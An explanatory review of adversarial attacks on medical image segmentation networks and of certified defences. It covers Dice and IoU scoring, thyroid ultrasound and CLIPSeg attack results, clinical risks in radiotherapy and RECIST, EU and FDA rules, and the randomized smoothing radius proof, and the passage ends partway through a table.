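# Certifying medical image segmentation models against adversarial perturbations

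## Medical segmentation, adversarial perturbations and certificates

Medical image segmentation labels every pixel of a medical image with what it shows, such as lung, tumour or background. Physicians now routinely use segmentations produced by neural networks in screening, diagnosis and prognosis. Like other image-processing networks, these are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are deliberately chosen changes to an image that are too faint to notice but make the output badly wrong. Certification attempts to rule this out with a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, that no change below a stated size can alter the labels it covers. Researchers first produced such guarantees for networks that output a single label per image. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) extended one of the methods to large segmentation networks,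 and *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) applied it to chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopies.

### From an image to a mask

A digital chest X-ray is a grid of brightness values, which researchers usually scale so that 0 is black and 1 is white. The JSRT dataset, one of those that Laousy and colleagues used, holds 247 chest X-rays with outlines of the lungs, heart and clavicles (collarbones). Each image enters the network at 512 × 512 pixels, so the input is 262,144 numbers. The output, called a segmentation mask, is a grid of the same size that labels each pixel as lung, heart, clavicle or background. For a 3D scan, the mask labels each voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel.

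The network gives each pixel a score for each class, and the mask records the class with the highest score. Segmentation is therefore classification repeated a quarter of a million times, except that the score at a pixel depends on a wide area around it, so a change in one part of the image can alter labels in another. *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) introduced the design that most medical networks descend from. The first half of a U-Net shrinks the image step by step to gather context, and the second half enlarges the result, mixing in fine detail from the first half so that the labels land on the right pixels.

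### Scoring a mask

Researchers judge a mask by comparing it with a reference mask, usually one that an expert has drawn. Let A be the set of pixels that the network labels as clavicle and B the set of clavicle pixels in the reference, and write |A| for the number of pixels in A. The two standard scores are

Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A ∩ B is the set of pixels in both regions and A ∪ B the set of pixels in at least one. IoU stands for "intersection over union". Both scores run from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical regions. Dice is by far the most common score in medical imaging, according to Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2021), in *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics*.

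Suppose a piece of clavicle fills a block two pixels high and four pixels wide, and the network predicts the same block shifted one pixel to the right. Each region has 8 pixels and they share 6, so the Dice score is 12/16 = 0.75. Together they cover 10 pixels, so the IoU is 6/10 = 0.60. For a single mask, either score determines the other through IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice), and the IoU is never higher than the Dice score.

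The same slip barely lowers the Dice score of a large organ. If the block were 100 pixels wide, the score would be 0.99. Overlap scores penalize small and thin structures more heavily, so when a table shows clavicles doing worse than lungs, the gap may partly reflect their size and shape. Pixel accuracy, the share of all pixels with the right label, is too lenient on small structures. In a 10 × 10 image containing the small clavicle block, the misplaced mask gets 4 pixels wrong, for an accuracy of 96%. A network that missed the clavicle altogether would still reach 92%.

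Laousy and colleagues tested ResUNet++, a descendant of U-Net, on unaltered JSRT images and obtained Dice scores of 0.97 for the lungs, 0.94 for the heart and 0.93 for the clavicles. These scores measure agreement with a reference segmentation, which only approximates the anatomy. Reinke and colleagues point out that experts often disagree about where an object's boundary runs.

### How a small change does large damage

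An adversarial perturbation is a small change, δ, that someone chooses in order to make the network err. It has one entry for each pixel, and the network receives x + δ in place of the image x. Saying that δ is small requires a way to measure it, and two measures dominate the field:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest absolute change to any one pixel

‖δ‖2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank two changes to an image in opposite order. Brightening every pixel of a 512 × 512 X-ray by one grey level out of 255 is a change with an ℓ∞ norm of 1/255, or about 0.004, and an ℓ2 norm of 512/255, or about 2. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 in both norms. The single-pixel change is therefore smaller in the ℓ2 norm but 255 times as large in the ℓ∞ norm. Most attacks on segmentation networks use an ℓ∞ limit and most certificates use an ℓ2 limit, so it is unsafe to compare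 their numbers directly.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of why faint changes can matter so much. Much of what a network computes is close to linear. In the simplest case, a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If each pixel changes by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, all the changes push the score in the same direction. The total shift is ε × n × m, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. For a 512 × 512 image and a change of one grey level (ε = 1/255), the shift is about 1,028m. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. If all the weights were of equal size, it would typically move the score by about 2m. A network can therefore cope well with ordinary image noise and still fail under a perturbation that is no stronger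 but lines up with its weights.

Real networks are not linear, and the attacker finds the damaging direction from the gradient, which shows how fast the network's error changes as each pixel changes. For segmentation, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, write the attacker's problem as

maximise over δ: Σₐ L(f(x + δ)ₐ, yₐ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

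Here f is the network, a runs over all the pixels, yₐ is the correct label of pixel a, and L is a loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from that label. The attacker computes the gradient of the sum, moves the image a small step along it, cuts the change back to the permitted size and repeats, often for hundreds of steps. Computing the gradient requires access to the network's internals, but an attacker without that access can use the model's answers alone. The US standards agency NIST (2025) reports that recent attacks of this kind on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

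### Empirical defences and why they fall

The designers of an empirical defence gather evidence for it by attacking the defended network with the methods they know and reporting how well it holds up. Adversarial training is the main example. At each training step, the designer computes perturbed versions of the training images that fool the current network, then trains on them with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues made this practical with a one-step attack. On images of handwritten digits, their network's error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Researchers are still refining the method for segmentation, most recently in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

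Empirical defences have a poor record. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, for instance by passing the image through a step with no usable derivative. This stops attacks that follow the gradient, but damaging perturbations still exist. Attacks using an approximate gradient broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Two years later Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more, even though the designers of those defences had already tried attacks tailored to them. The 2018 study did not find that adversarial training relied on spoiled gradients, but the adversarially trained network it examined still classified only 47% of small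 colour photographs correctly under attack.

Segmentation models can also look more robust than they are because they are harder to attack well. An attacker tries to change the predictions for more than 100,000 pixels at once, but with the usual loss, the pixels that are already wrong have the largest gradients, so the attack keeps focusing on them. Croce and colleagues designed losses that give those pixels less weight. On the same adversarially trained network, one of their own, and with the same limit of ε = 12/255, an earlier attack left 56.6% of pixels correct and their combined attack left 28.1%. An older adversarially trained network, DDC-AT, dropped from 92.8% to 0.2% at the much smaller limit of 2/255.

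Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, then ran ten attacks against 22 such networks, including those of Croce and colleagues. Networks trained on equal parts clean and perturbed images had no robustness. Training only on perturbed images helped somewhat but reduced accuracy on clean ones. One network trained this way labelled 39% of all pixels correctly under attack, but its accuracy on clean photographs was 79%, compared with 92% for ordinary training. Among object pixels alone, it labelled 41% correctly before any attack and 8% after. The networks of Croce and colleagues did best, but seemed to protect large objects at the expense of small ones. The test images were street scenes and everyday photographs, so the numbers do not transfer to X-rays, but if the pattern did, segmentation of the clavicles would degrade before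 that of the lungs. Attacks have also been designed specifically for medical images. For thyroid ultrasound, Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, devised one whose effect was not significantly reduced by any of the defences they tried.

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one perturbation that works, whereas a defender has to show that none does. Ten failed attacks are some evidence that a model is safe, but an eleventh could still succeed.

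### What a certificate adds

A certificate covers every perturbation in a set, rather than a list of attacks. For one pixel, it guarantees that the pixel's predicted label is the same in x + δ as in the original image x for every δ with ‖δ‖2 ≤ R, where R is the certified radius. The set contains too many perturbations to test individually, so the guarantee requires a proof about the model's behavior. If the proof is sound, no future attack within the radius can change the pixel's label. The guarantee does not cover perturbations larger than R or changes that the norm measures badly.

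Each pixel has a true radius, the smallest perturbation size at which its label can be changed. Computing this radius exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem is coNP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Certification methods instead compute a lower bound on the radius, while successful attacks give an upper bound. If a certificate holds up to 0.5 and the best known attack succeeds at 1.2, the true radius lies between those values, and a better proof or a better attack would narrow the gap.

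Most certified results on medical images come from randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image and leaves a small, adjustable chance that the certificate is false. Certificates also take a lot of computation and often cover only small perturbations. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), a study of attacks on current AI models, reviews defences and describes the certified radii from smoothing as typically smaller than perturbations that people cannot see.

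### Correct, stable and proved stable

A certificate for a segmentation mask proves that no perturbation within a given radius would change the mask. It does not show that the mask is correct, which depends on how the mask compares with the anatomy, or in practice with a reference mask. A mask can also be stable without anyone having a certificate for it.

A certified mask can still be wrong, because a certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable. A network that labelled every pixel of every X-ray as background could easily be certified at any radius, yet its Dice score for the lungs would be 0. More realistically, a network that consistently mistakes a shadow for part of the heart can have a valid certificate for the mislabelled pixels. A pixel can also be correct and stable but go uncertified because the certification method is too weak to prove its stability.

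Papers differ on whether the certified radius depends on the correct label. The theorem of Fischer and colleagues does not use the correct label and only compares the labels before and after the perturbation. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) defines the radius relative to the correct label, so a pixel that is wrong from the start has a radius of zero. This definition combines correctness with stability, and computing it requires a reference mask, which researchers have for their test images but a hospital does not have for a new patient's scan. A certificate computed at the hospital can therefore cover only stability, and any confidence that the mask is correct has to come from the network's performance on earlier images.

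In medicine, certification also has an older meaning, a regulatory decision about whether a company may sell a product for a stated purpose. Examples are the European CE mark and clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A robustness certificate is a theorem about one model's output on one image, and neither kind of certification implies the other. When Laousy and colleagues wrote in 2023, segmentation products were already receiving FDA and CE approval, but medical segmentation still lacked certified defences.

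## What small changes do to medical segmentations, and what is at stake

Certificates are worthwhile only if small image changes damage medical masks in practice and the damaged masks can harm patients. There is strong evidence that the masks are damaged, but the evidence of harm to patients is mostly indirect, because researchers usually measure errors in the mask and not their effects on patients.

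### An attack on thyroid ultrasound

The most recent attack study (Dietrich and McShannon, November 2026) concerns thyroid nodules, lumps in the gland that doctors measure and follow with ultrasound. The dataset covers 192 nodules from a single hospital. A U-Net trained on 140 of them reached a mean Dice score of 0.76 on single frames of 31 others.

The attacker in this study can send the network up to 500 altered versions of an image and sees only the masks it returns. The first attack exploits speckle, the grainy texture in every ultrasound image. It strengthens the grain near the edge of the latest mask and keeps whichever version lowers the Dice score most. The second attack uses a Fourier transform to split the image into patterns ranging from coarse to fine, shifts the mid-sized ones, which carry much of the tissue texture, and reassembles the image.

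The speckle attack cut the mean Dice score from 0.76 to 0.47, and the frequency attack cut it to 0.65. The effect varied widely between nodules, with the speckle attack lowering the score for one by 0.04 and for another by 0.78. Dietrich and McShannon also ran a generic attack that alters one pixel at a time and uses no knowledge of ultrasound. With the same 500 queries, it lowered the score by 0.01. A developer who tested only with the generic attack would have thought the model robust.

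The speckle perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of 5.9. On a 256 × 256 image, that is a typical change of about 6 grey levels out of 255 per pixel, although the largest change to any pixel was about 69 levels. The altered images scored 0.94 on SSIM, a similarity index on which identical images score 1, compared with 0.82 for those altered by the frequency attack. No radiologist or sonographer looked at the images, so it is unknown whether a person would notice the changes.

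Dietrich and McShannon tried three defences that alter the input image and need no retraining. Random preprocessing averages the model's output over five copies of the image, each slightly rescaled and blurred. Denoising applies a fixed blur and a filter that removes isolated bright or dark pixels. The ensemble makes five copies with random shifts, blur, noise and brightness changes, then gives more weight to predictions that agree with the majority. It loosely resembles randomized smoothing, but uses only five copies and does not prove that the result is robust. The table shows how much Dice score each defence regained and, in brackets, the average share of the loss it recovered.

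| Attack | Dice after attack | Random preprocessing | Denoising | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle | 0.47 | +0.09 (29%) | +0.10 (36%) | +0.08 (28%) |
| Frequency | 0.65 | +0.02 (17%) | +0.01 (21%) | +0.01 (8%) |

None of the defences lowered the Dice score on unaltered images by more than about 0.003, so there is little reason not to use one. But the best of them left almost two thirds of the damage from the speckle attack. The gains against the frequency attack were not statistically significant, but with only 31 images, the test had less than a 5% chance of detecting gains that small, so this result doesn't show that the defences are useless. They helped the model find more of the nodule but also led it to mark more healthy tissue as nodule, and the two effects nearly cancelled out in the Dice score.

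The attacker in the experiment had an advantage over a real one because it could use the radiologists' reference mask to judge which perturbation did the most damage. A real attacker would have to use a substitute, such as how far the mask moves from the model's first answer. But the attack may also have been weaker than a real one, because the attacker did not know about the defences. The record of empirical defences shows that attacks designed around a defence usually do better.

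### Other scans and promptable models

Models that take instructions from the user are vulnerable too. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (Budathoki and Dhakal, 2025) attacks CLIPSeg, a model that segments whatever a text prompt names, after adapting it to polyps, skin lesions and ultrasound images of the heart. The attacker has full access to the network's gradients. The paper compares a one-step attack with a 40-step attack at several limits ε on the change to any one pixel. The table shows Dice scores.

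| Images | No attack | One step, ε = 0.01 | 40 steps, ε = 0.01 | One step, ε = 0.1 | 40 steps, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Skin lesions | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Heart ultrasound | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.15 |

Segmentation degraded most on the heart images. Budathoki and Dhakal suggest that this is because they are greyscale, whereas a colour image has three channels and an attack may leave some of them intact. That may be so, but the 40-step attack also evidently missed more damaging perturbations of the colour images, which could also explain the difference. The 40-step attack is allowed to use the one-step perturbation, so if well tuned it should do at least as much damage, but on skin lesions it did less. On polyps, it did less damage at ε = 0.03 (Dice 0.79) than at 0.01 (0.71), although the larger limit permits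 every perturbation that the smaller one does. The skin lesion scores therefore probably overstate the model's robustness.

Budathoki and Dhakal also looked for a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that spoils the segmentation of every image, and did not find one. Such a pattern would be convenient for a real attacker, who could compute it once and add it to each new scan.

Many recent medical models, including MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, are adapted from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines whatever a user marks with a point or a box. Since anyone can download SAM, an attacker can prepare perturbations on the public model and use them against a private model adapted from it. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, did this using only SAM's encoder, the part that turns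 the image into features, and just 40 images from SAM's training set. Their perturbations also worked on adapted models, including some whose encoders had been completely retuned. They tested models for tasks such as finding shadows, camouflaged animals and roads, so their results don't show how large the effect would be on medical models. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (2024) did include a medical target, a version of SAM adapted to outline 13 organs in abdominal CT.

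Small changes to the prompt, such as the box a user draws around an object, can also change the segmentation. *BREPS* (2026) reports a user study with thousands of hand-drawn boxes, in which mask quality varied substantially between users' boxes for the same object and model. The paper then searches for the boxes that a person might plausibly draw but that produce the worst masks, using ten datasets that include medical images. A certificate that covers changes to pixels does not cover a badly placed box.

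*How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?* (Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2022) lowered the IoU of a U-Net for cell nuclei by up to 18% with an attack that only removed fine detail from the images. *On Frequency Domain Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation* (Hanif, Naseer and colleagues, 2025) extended frequency attacks to 3D scans.

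*Generalizability, robustness, and correction bias of segmentations of thoracic organs at risk*, a 2025 study of chest CT, tested models that outline the oesophagus, trachea, heart and aorta. Their average Dice score was about 0.93, and they held up well under procedural noise, a set of ready-made disruptive patterns. This is a much weaker test than a gradient attack because the attacker does not fit the pattern to the network. Even so, large, well-defined organs in CT may be an easier case than nodules in ultrasound.

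### From a damaged mask to a clinical decision

Segmentation masks affect patients most directly in radiotherapy. Before treatment, a clinician outlines the tumour and the healthy organs around it, and planning software shapes the radiation dose to fit those outlines. Automatic contouring is attractive because outlining by hand is slow. The Society of Radiographers' *AI auto contouring in radiotherapy* cites a head and neck study in which automatic contouring took six minutes instead of three hours.

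In modern radiotherapy, the dose falls steeply at the edge of the target, which spares nearby tissue. *Automatic Segmentation of Anatomical Structures from CT Scans of Thorax for RTP* notes that this also makes treatment vulnerable to inaccurate outlines. An outline that stops short of a tumour's edge may leave part of the tumour underdosed, and a misplaced outline of the spinal cord may cause the planning software to protect the wrong tissue.

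The location of a segmentation error matters as much as its size. *Geometrically focused training and evaluation of organs‐at‐risk segmentation via deep learning* (Ni and Rink, 2025) gives the example of cervical cancer treatment with a radiation source placed inside the body. Planners limit the dose to the two cubic centimetres of each healthy organ that receive the most radiation, so only the part of the organ near the target affects the plan. Two masks with the same Dice score can therefore have very different consequences. An attack that lowers the Dice score by 0.1 could be harmless if the errors fall on the side of the bladder far from the target, while a smaller drop could be serious if they fall on the near side.

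Schanne, Cuenot and colleagues (2026) come closest to a clinical measurement in *Assessing the robustness and clinical evaluation of a deep-learning segmentation model*. They trained a network to outline head and neck tumours on paired PET and CT scans, then degraded the scans with simulated artefacts. Two radiation oncologists rated the outlines on a five-point scale, where 3 meant that the outline needed some modification and anything lower meant it was unusable. For tumours in the lymph nodes, 73.4% of ratings were 3 or higher on clean scans, compared with 27.9% on scans with the three most damaging artefacts. For the primary tumour, the share fell only from 79.7% to 77.8%.

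This shows that degraded images can produce outlines that clinicians reject, but not that patients would have received the wrong dose, because the oncologists rejected those outlines. The comparison is also rough. The degraded set had only 18 cases, from different patients than the 32 clean cases, and its images were changed by artefacts rather than attacks.

Clinical review is the main safeguard against a bad contour, but it is imperfect. In the chest CT study, automatic outlines that experts had corrected were still significantly biased towards the software's version, compared with outlines drawn from scratch. Reviewers would probably catch an obvious failure, such as a missing tumour. They might only partly correct a boundary that is wrong by a few millimetres, and a careful attacker would aim for such subtle errors.

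Segmentation errors can also cause harm by distorting tumour measurements. Under RECIST, the standard criteria for judging whether a cancer drug works, a fall of at least 30% in the summed diameters of the measured tumours counts as a partial response. A rise of at least 20%, and at least 5 mm, counts as progression and is often a reason to change treatment. Suppose a patient has a single round tumour, 30 mm across, that has not changed since the last scan. If software reads the diameter from a correctly centred mask 36 mm across, the patient appears to have progressed, although the mask's Dice score is still 0.82. A mask 21 mm across would suggest a partial response, at a Dice score of 0.66. A shifted mask of the right size could have either score and leave the diameter unchanged.

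Attacks can easily push scores below these levels, but the thyroid network averaged 0.76 even before any attack. A model's ordinary errors can thus be large enough to change a decision, if they all lie in one direction. An attacker can also control the errors, enlarging the tumour on one scan and leaving the next alone. Dietrich and McShannon note that errors of the size they found could affect nodule measurements and size-based treatment decisions, but they did not test any such decisions, so the harm is inferred from how doctors use the measurements.

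The evidence bears even less directly on surgical guidance. A surgeon who follows a highlighted boundary needs to know how far it might be from the real one, and overlap scores don't measure that distance. For each case, Schanne and colleagues measured the distance that covers 95% of the boundary errors. Its median on clean scans was 9.2 mm for primary tumours and 17.6 mm for tumours in the lymph nodes. Errors like these would matter near a nerve or an artery. But these are radiotherapy contours, and only a test on a surgical system would show whether an attack leads to a wrong cut.

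In colonoscopy, the doctor mainly needs the software to draw attention to polyps. Budathoki and Dhakal's 40-step attack lowered the mean Dice score for polyps to 0.48 at ε = 0.1. The software could have half covered every polyp, leaving a highlight the doctor would still see, or missed about half the polyps and segmented the rest well. The mean Dice score is therefore not enough to determine how many polyps would be missed. A live colonoscopy also produces many frames of each polyp, and an attacker would have to spoil most of them.

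### Who could alter an image

All of this assumes that someone can get an altered image to the model. Dietrich and McShannon describe two settings where a person could at least query a model. Some cloud services accept uploaded scans and return masks, so anyone with an account can experiment. Hospitals also connect AI software to their image archives, which may give staff indirect access through their ordinary work. To harm a particular patient, the attacker would then need to replace that patient's scan, either before upload or in the archive. An insider, or an intruder who had compromised the archive, could do this.

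One possible motive for an attack is fraud. A clinic might be paid more for treating larger tumours, or the sponsor of a drug trial might profit if tumours appeared to shrink. An attacker might also want to harm a patient or the hospital's reputation. These are plausible incentives rather than documented cases. The attacks above only lower the Dice score, but fraud would require changing the mask in a specific way. A gradient attack can do this simply by replacing the reference mask with the desired one.

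An intruder with access to the archive could also use cruder methods, such as deleting scans or editing reports. An adversarial perturbation is attractive because the scan still looks normal to a radiologist who opens it to check. This attack therefore makes most sense where people rely on the software's output and only glance at the image.

Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, consider adversarial attacks generally no major concern for clinical MRI systems, because those systems are typically closed and require a password. The argument is convincing for the software they study, which turns the scanner's raw signals into an image. It is weaker for segmentation, which may run outside the scanner, on a cloud service or on archived images. Passwords also do little against insiders. Still, an attacker needs access, technical skill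 and a reason to prefer this method to simpler ones, and that combination is probably rare.

Attacks are also worth studying when there are no attackers, because researchers use them to analyse robustness, as Heckel and colleagues point out. If no change below a certain size can spoil a mask, then no scanner noise below that size can spoil it either. A worst-case test may also reveal that a model depends on fine texture that differs between scanners. The strength of this argument depends on how models cope with ordinary variation.

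### Ordinary variation between images

On some tasks, small changes to the image have very little effect on segmentation. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (Basu, 2026) tested SAM on the spleen in 1,051 slices of abdominal CT, using ten changes meant to imitate differences between scanners, including blur, noise, lower resolution and altered contrast. The mean Dice score was 0.915 on the original slices and never changed by more than 0.008. It rose slightly in most conditions, perhaps because blurring removed noise. The share of failures, defined as slices with a Dice score below 0.5, was 0.67% on the original slices and between 0.38% and 0.76% on the altered ones, with no significant increase in any condition.

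The pixel changes in these shifts were not small. The milder noise setting, with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels, amounts to an ℓ2 norm of about 20 over a 512 × 512 slice. Per pixel, it is stronger than the speckle attack that lowered the thyroid model's score by 0.29. The comparison is loose because the models and organs differ, but random noise is expected to do less damage than a chosen perturbation of similar size.

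The test was also lenient because Basu gave SAM a box drawn tightly around the true spleen on every slice, and Basu describes the results as an upper bound for that reason. For an elliptical organ, a model that ignored the image and filled in the box would have a Dice score of 0.88. The spleen is less regular, but a score below 0.5 is still hard to produce with such a prompt. There were also only seven failures on the original slices, which makes it hard to study how failures change.

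Prompts can matter more than image quality. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) reports that MedSAM had a Dice score of about 0.80 on degraded medical images when prompted with boxes and 0.20 when prompted with points. MedSAM's developers trained it with boxes, so much of the gap probably comes from the change in prompt type rather than the degradation.

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang et al., 2026) tested a wider range of conditions, applying 19 kinds of perturbation to images for MedSAM and SAM-Med2D at up to five levels of severity. IoU fell by an average of 0.019 for brain tumours in MRI and 0.050 for polyps, the most sensitive dataset. Nine of the fifteen most damaging perturbations were specific to medical imaging, such as light reflections in endoscopy and motion artefacts in retinal scans. The loss also varied with the method of adaptation. Models with all their weights retrained lost 0.025 on average,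 while those adapted with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, lost 0.048.

These averages are modest, but rare artefacts can do much more harm. In the head and neck study, blur, ghosting and patient motion lowered the median Dice score by less than 0.05. Spike noise (stripes caused by faulty signal readings) and bias fields (gradual drifts in brightness across the image) sometimes erased a lymph node tumour from the mask entirely. Severe motion during the PET scan could create false bright spots that looked like diseased nodes.

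The argument for using worst-case testing to judge everyday reliability is only partly convincing. Models often tolerate ordinary changes larger than a successful attack, so failing under attack does not predict failure in the clinic. The changes that do cause failures, such as brightness drift, tend to be large and structured. A certificate for small perturbations would cover them only if its radius were big enough. Hospitals would learn more about these risks by testing models directly on artefacts from their own scanners.

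### What regulators require

The EU AI Act explicitly mentions adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make the model err. AI software that counts as a medical device is generally high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, as most diagnostic software must be.

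The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU law already regulates, including medical devices. Manufacturers must still follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires software to be reliable and secure but does not mention adversarial examples.

In its guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices, revised in June 2025, the US FDA asks manufacturers to model the threats to a device, assess the risks and submit the results of security tests, including attempts to break in. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers AI in more detail and lists model evasion, in which someone crafts an input to deceive the model, among the threats. These recommendations are not binding in themselves, but US law imposes some cybersecurity duties on makers of connected devices.

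None of these texts requires a mathematical certificate, specifies a perturbation size that a model must withstand, or sets a minimum Dice score under attack. A manufacturer could submit a certificate as evidence of robustness, but could also rely on attack tests, access controls and human review.

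## How added noise certifies a single label

A manufacturer that wanted a certificate would most likely use randomized smoothing, because it works with networks of any size and design. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a guarantee for classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and later work on segmentation masks builds on that guarantee. Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for the same method, but with smaller radii.

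### A vote over noisy copies

Take a classifier that labels chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. To smooth it, add random noise to every pixel of an X-ray, record the label, and repeat many times with fresh noise. The label that comes up most often is the output of the smoothed model. In symbols,

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here f is the base model, g is the smoothed model and ε is the noise. The last expression means that each pixel gets its own random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level.

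The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a 512 × 512 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 256, while certified radii at that noise level are below 2. An attacker can often flip the base model's answer on a single image with a tiny change, but the vote depends on the base model's answers across a wide region around that image. A tiny change shifts this region only slightly, so the old and new regions mostly overlap.

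The certificate applies to the smoothed model, not the base model. A perturbation far smaller than the certified radius may still fool the base model when it runs once, without noise. The two models can also disagree about an unaltered image. If a hospital certified the smoothed model's vote but displayed the base model's label to save time, the guarantee would not cover the displayed label.

### The certified radius

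Let pA be the probability that the base model gives a noisy copy the most common label, A, and let pB be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed model's output remains A for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into a number of standard deviations. Half the curve lies below the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. Ninety per cent lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

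Most papers use a simpler form. The runner-up cannot have a probability above 1 − pA, and putting that value in place of pB gives

R = σ Φ⁻¹(pA)

This radius is positive only if pA is above one half. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, it is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the remaining 10% of votes were split evenly between two other classes, pB would be 0.05 and the full formula would give 0.73. The simple form therefore gives a smaller radius when several classes share the remaining votes. The difference is usually small because most of those votes tend to go to a single runner-up, as Cohen and colleagues found.

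### Why the radius holds

The noisy copies of x form a round cloud of points centred on x, in a space with one dimension for each pixel. Adding δ to the image moves the whole cloud by a distance ‖δ‖ without changing its shape. The only fact the proof uses about the base model is that it outputs A on a share pA of the original cloud. The proof then identifies the worst base model consistent with that fact, the one that outputs A on the smallest possible share of the moved cloud.

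*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) sets this up as a knapsack problem. The region where the model outputs A is built from small pieces of the space, and each piece adds to the region's share of both the original cloud and the moved cloud. The share of the original cloud must reach pA, and the worst case is the region that meets this requirement with the smallest share of the moved cloud. To build it, we add the pieces with the least moved cloud per unit of original cloud first. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, that ratio depends only on how far a piece lies in the direction of δ, and it rises steadily in that direction. The worst-case model therefore outputs A everywhere up to a certain distance and nowhere beyond it, so its boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson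 lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart.

Only one dimension now matters. Along the direction of δ, the cloud is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the boundary has to lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) beyond x for the region to hold a share pA. Moving the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖ shortens that distance by the same amount. The share of the moved cloud that still gets the label A is

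Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

and no base model with the same pA can have a lower one. In the example, a perturbation of size 0.3 can reduce A's share from 0.90 to 0.75 at worst, and one of size 0.6 can reduce it to 0.53. The share reaches one half at 0.64, which is the certified radius. The full formula comes from applying the same reasoning to the runner-up, whose share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). R is the size at which the two bounds meet.

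No formula that uses only pA and pB can certify a radius larger than R, because the base model could be the flat-boundary classifier, whose vote changes just beyond R. Real networks are rarely this worst case, so their true radius is usually larger. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme example in which the smoothed model gives the same label everywhere, yet the theorem certifies a radius close to zero.

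As Fillioux and colleagues point out, smoothing certifies the label but not the model's confidence in it. In the example, a perturbation within the certified radius can lower the vote for A from 90% to barely more than half. Such a perturbation could mislead a doctor who treats a 90% vote as strong evidence and a 55% vote as a reason to look again.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

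1. Run the base model on n₀ noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as a guess for A.
2. Run it on n fresh noisy copies and count how many receive that label.
3. Calculate a lower bound on pA from this count.
4. If the bound is above one half, put it into R = σΦ⁻¹(pA) and output the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

Their usual settings are n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and a failure probability of α = 0.001. The lower bound on pA is the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard tool for estimating a probability from a count. It is the smallest value of pA for which a count at least as high as the observed one has probability α or more.

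The table shows how the number of copies affects the radius for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Fresh copies (n) | Lower bound on pA if 90% agree | Radius if 90% agree | Radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
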